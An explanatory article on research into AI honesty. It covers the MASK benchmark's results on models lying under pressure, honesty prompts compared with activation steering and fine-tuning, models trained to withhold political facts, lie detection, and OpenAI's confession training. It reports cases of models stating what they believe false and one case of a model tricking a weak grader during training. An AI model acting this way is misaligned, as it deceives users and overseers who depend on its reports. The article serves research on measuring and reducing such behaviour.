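| Inconsistent | Any | No belief, not counted as a lie |

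Ren's team avoided pressure prompts that present new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its answer in response. They also left out obvious fiction, such as a request to say the moon is made of cheese. The program doesn't test for intent to deceive. The scenarios are meant to establish that intent, since someone could plausibly use the false press statement to mislead readers.

When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. About one automatic verdict in seven may therefore be wrong or debatable, which makes small differences between models less reliable than the overall results.

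### What the MASK tests found

These are some of the published results from March 2025, starting with the model that lied least:

| Model | Examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so an evasion counts the same as an honest answer. A model that evaded every question would score 100%. No model stated its belief openly in more than 46% of the examples, so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least 27% of the examples must have been evasions or cases without a consistent belief.

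Many of the models that lied under pressure had the facts right, and the strongest ones accurately answered more than 70% of the neutral questions. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on how much it learned in pretraining.

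The scoring may exaggerate how much honesty falls as models get larger. MASK can record a lie only when a model has a consistent belief, and smaller models contradict themselves more often on the neutral questions, so they have fewer chances to be scored as lying. The result is still good evidence that greater knowledge doesn't make models more honest, but weaker evidence that larger models are less honest.

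Some evidence supports calling these statements lies. After GPT-4o responded under pressure, Ren's team sent a follow-up message inviting it to step out of its role and say whether its response was true. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases, so the model could often identify its own false statement once the pressure was gone.

All these models are now old, so their 2025 lie rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the models people use today. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that few of the newer models came with a reported MASK score, and announces a new run with results to follow in later posts. Scale Labs also keeps a leaderboard based on the 500 private examples.

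### An honesty instruction compared with a change inside the model

Ren and colleagues then tried to reduce the lying in two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. In one method, they added a sentence telling the model to respond honestly and truthfully, placed before the scenario's own system prompt as if a developer had written it. The full prompt therefore contained a general request for honesty followed by a specific reason to lie.

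The other method changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each training text *x*, the team made one version that asked for honesty (*x*⁺) and one that asked for dishonesty (*x*⁻). They then trained small additions to the weights so that the activations for the ordinary text moved towards

target(x) = a(x) + α · [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)],

where *a* stands for the activations and α sets the strength of the change. The difference in brackets captures what changes inside the model when the text asks for honesty. After training, the model should behave a little as though the request were always there.

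| Gain in honesty score (points) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Trained change to activations | 6.6 | 13.1 |

The instruction did better on the smaller model and the trained change did better on the larger one, with average gains close to 10 points for both. Ren and colleagues argue that developers need something more robust than prompt engineering. They may be right, but in this experiment the trained change was no more effective on average than a one-sentence instruction. Part of each gain could also come from evasion, because the score rises whenever a model gives a non-answer instead of a lie. The experiment did not test checking steps.

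### Measuring what a checking step adds

A test of whether checking steps reduce dishonesty should compare an instruction alone with the same instruction plus the checking steps, because the instruction may account for most of the improvement. In an invented example of excessive agreement, where a model goes along with a user's false belief, the model confirms users' delusions in 80 of 100 conversations. An instruction not to agree too readily lowers that to 20, and adding a step in which the model reviews its own response lowers it to 18. The full prompt prevents 62 confirmations, but the review step accounts for only two of them.

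To measure what the review could do by itself, the tester would also need to test the review step alone. When the two are combined, the instruction has already dealt with the easy cases, many of which the review might have prevented without it.

Counting how often a model confirms a user's delusion also reveals little about what the model took to be true. The model may have recognized the delusion and agreed anyway, which would be dishonest, or the user's account may have persuaded it. An instruction against agreement can make the model reject true claims, so the test also needs users with unusual but true beliefs.

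### Models trained to withhold facts

In the MASK scenarios, the pressure to lie comes from the conversation, but it can also come from training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied open models whose Chinese developers had trained them to withhold certain political facts. The models often deny these facts or leave them out, but they occasionally state them correctly, so the information must be in the weights.

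The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts. They compared instructions to be honest, examples of truthful answers in the context, and fine-tuning on honesty data. The examples and fine-tuning data did not cover the withheld topics, so they could not have taught the models the missing facts.

Examples and fine-tuning were more reliable than an instruction. How much an instruction helped depended heavily on the model, as did the best wording. One model did best when told directly to be completely honest, and the other when described as a neutral encyclopedia. Fine-tuning made the largest difference for the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, that model stated 26% of the listed facts before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. Examples also worked well on three much larger models, which the researchers did not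 fine-tune.

Answers to random chat questions, which had nothing to do with truthfulness, also made the models considerably more truthful, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from the truthfulness of the examples. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that most of it comes from filling the context with earlier conversation, which may weaken a habit of withholding that the models learned mainly from single questions. If so, the prompt makes the models withhold less without making them value honesty more.

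Fine-tuning raises the same doubt. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though honesty data worked better. Truthfulness fell when the researchers kept the chat questions but replaced the answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model. Part of the effect of honesty fine-tuning may therefore come from undoing earlier training, and the source of the answers can matter as much as their subject.

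A placebo prompt is as necessary here as in a test of factual accuracy. Without the random chat examples, the researchers could easily have credited the whole gain to honesty. Complete answers also score higher on their measure, so a method can raise the score just by making a model write more. No method eliminated false answers.

### Fine-tuning on general honesty data

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study on its *Alignment Science Blog* of many ways to make dishonest models honest and detect their lies. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the study, the researchers used five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 65%.

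The training data took two main forms, which Casademunt's team later adapted. In one, a system prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly anyway. In the other, the model has just deceived someone and admits it when asked. Training on such admissions alone raised the average share of honest responses to 52%. In three of the five settings, developers had explicitly trained the models to lie, so the honesty training had to work against earlier training on subjects that the honesty data didn't cover. Even at 65%, about a third of the responses were not honest.

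The effect of honesty training seems to depend on including situations where the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice learns nothing about honesty from being trained to say so. Training for factual accuracy is different, because a correct answer to an ordinary question can be a useful example.

In self-report fine-tuning, as Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe it, the model answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then truthfully reports whether it lied. They found that a model trained this way makes more factual mistakes on similar questions, as one might expect when half of the first answers in its training data are false. Leaving out the lies is not a simple fix, because in an earlier experiment, training only on the second answers, which the model already gave honestly, had almost no effect on other tests.

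The Anthropic study also asked models to judge whether their own statements were lies. The summary gives AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.85, the model would rank such a pair wrongly about 15% of the time.

That is much better than models usually do at finding their own factual mistakes. A model that is sincerely wrong will often repeat its mistake, whereas a model that lied can give the correct answer once the reason to lie is gone. Pasting a doubtful statement into a separate conversation and asking whether it is true may therefore be a better test for lies than for sincere errors. The test works less well if the same hidden instructions or training apply in both conversations.

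Training a specialist lie detector doesn't clearly improve on prompting a model to detect lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies told by open models. On kinds of lies outside the training data, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones, and a larger model with only a prompt often beat them.

All these results rest on the assumption that the test models believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many models built for such tests don't hold such a belief. Training a model to state something false may partly convince it that the statement is true. Cooney's team built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the written reasoning. Without such a check, a low honesty rate could mean either that the technique is weak or that the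 model has no contrary belief to report.

### Rewarding confessions

In OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, the model gives its main answer as usual and then writes a separate report. Datamation's *OpenAI Forces AI to Confess Its Lies* describes the report as a detailed account of how the model did the task, including any rules it broke. A model that described a search it never ran could admit that in the report.

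Towards AI's *We’re Teaching AI to Lie. These Researchers Built a Truth Serum* explains that a second language model scores a model's report on its own behavior for accuracy, and that an honest admission brings no penalty. Suppose a model earns 1 point by cheating on a programming test and can earn another for an accurate report. It gets 2 points if it admits the cheating and 1 if it hides it. If the admission cancelled the point for the test, the model would get 1 point either way and have no reason to confess. The rule encourages accurate reporting but does not reduce the reward for cheating.

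It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to honesty. Before any confession training, GPT-5-Thinking confessed fairly well when prompted to, and light training improved its reports somewhat. When OpenAI's researchers examined the reports that missed a broken rule, they found no deliberate omissions before or after training. The trained model may just have been more thorough. On some tests, it also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

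In one experiment with a stronger incentive to cheat, the model learned during training to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words. Its confessions still came to disclose this error almost every time. This is encouraging because nobody had set out to teach the model to deceive. But the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so they can't tell how often the model would have confessed anyway.

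The most useful result for someone writing a prompt may be how well the untrained model did. A verification prompt could end by asking the model to list any statement it made mainly because an instruction required it. GPT-4o's admissions in the MASK scenarios also suggest that asking can work, although the request there came in a separate message designed to remove the pressure. Putting the request in the original prompt would leave the pressure in place, so a later message is probably better.

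### Choosing a prompt, training or both

An honesty instruction takes almost no effort to add, and anyone who can see it can judge whether it is reasonable. But the model must weigh it against every other instruction in the context. The MASK scenarios placed a general request for honesty before a specific reason to lie, and models still told many lies. A user's honesty instruction is less likely to work than a developer's, because the developer's instructions usually take precedence and are often hidden from the user.

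A developer can avoid much of this by removing the conflict. The tour company could delete the instruction to present the bridge as a triumph without accidents, and replace "Be honest" with "Give the number of deaths if a customer asks". Ren's team tested only a general request for honesty, so their results don't show whether a specific instruction would work better.

Training stays in place when someone edits the prompt or a conversation runs long. But outsiders can't read weights as they would a system prompt, so they have to test the model to find out what the training did. Results so far are mixed. Training on general honesty data reduced unrelated lies in Anthropic's settings, but self-report training added factual mistakes, and the change to Llama's activations helped one model twice as much as the other. Training can also make dishonesty persist, as in the Qwen models, whose training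 made them withhold facts.

A developer has good reason both to train the model against lies it would otherwise tell and to keep the prompt free of instructions that encourage lying. To find out what each contributes, a tester could run pressured questions through the original and the fine-tuned model, with and without an honesty instruction, and add a control arm with unrelated examples of the same length. The results should list honest statements, lies and evasions separately. If the tour company's chatbot changed the subject instead of denying the deaths, its MASK score would improve, but the customer still wouldn't know that 73 people had died.
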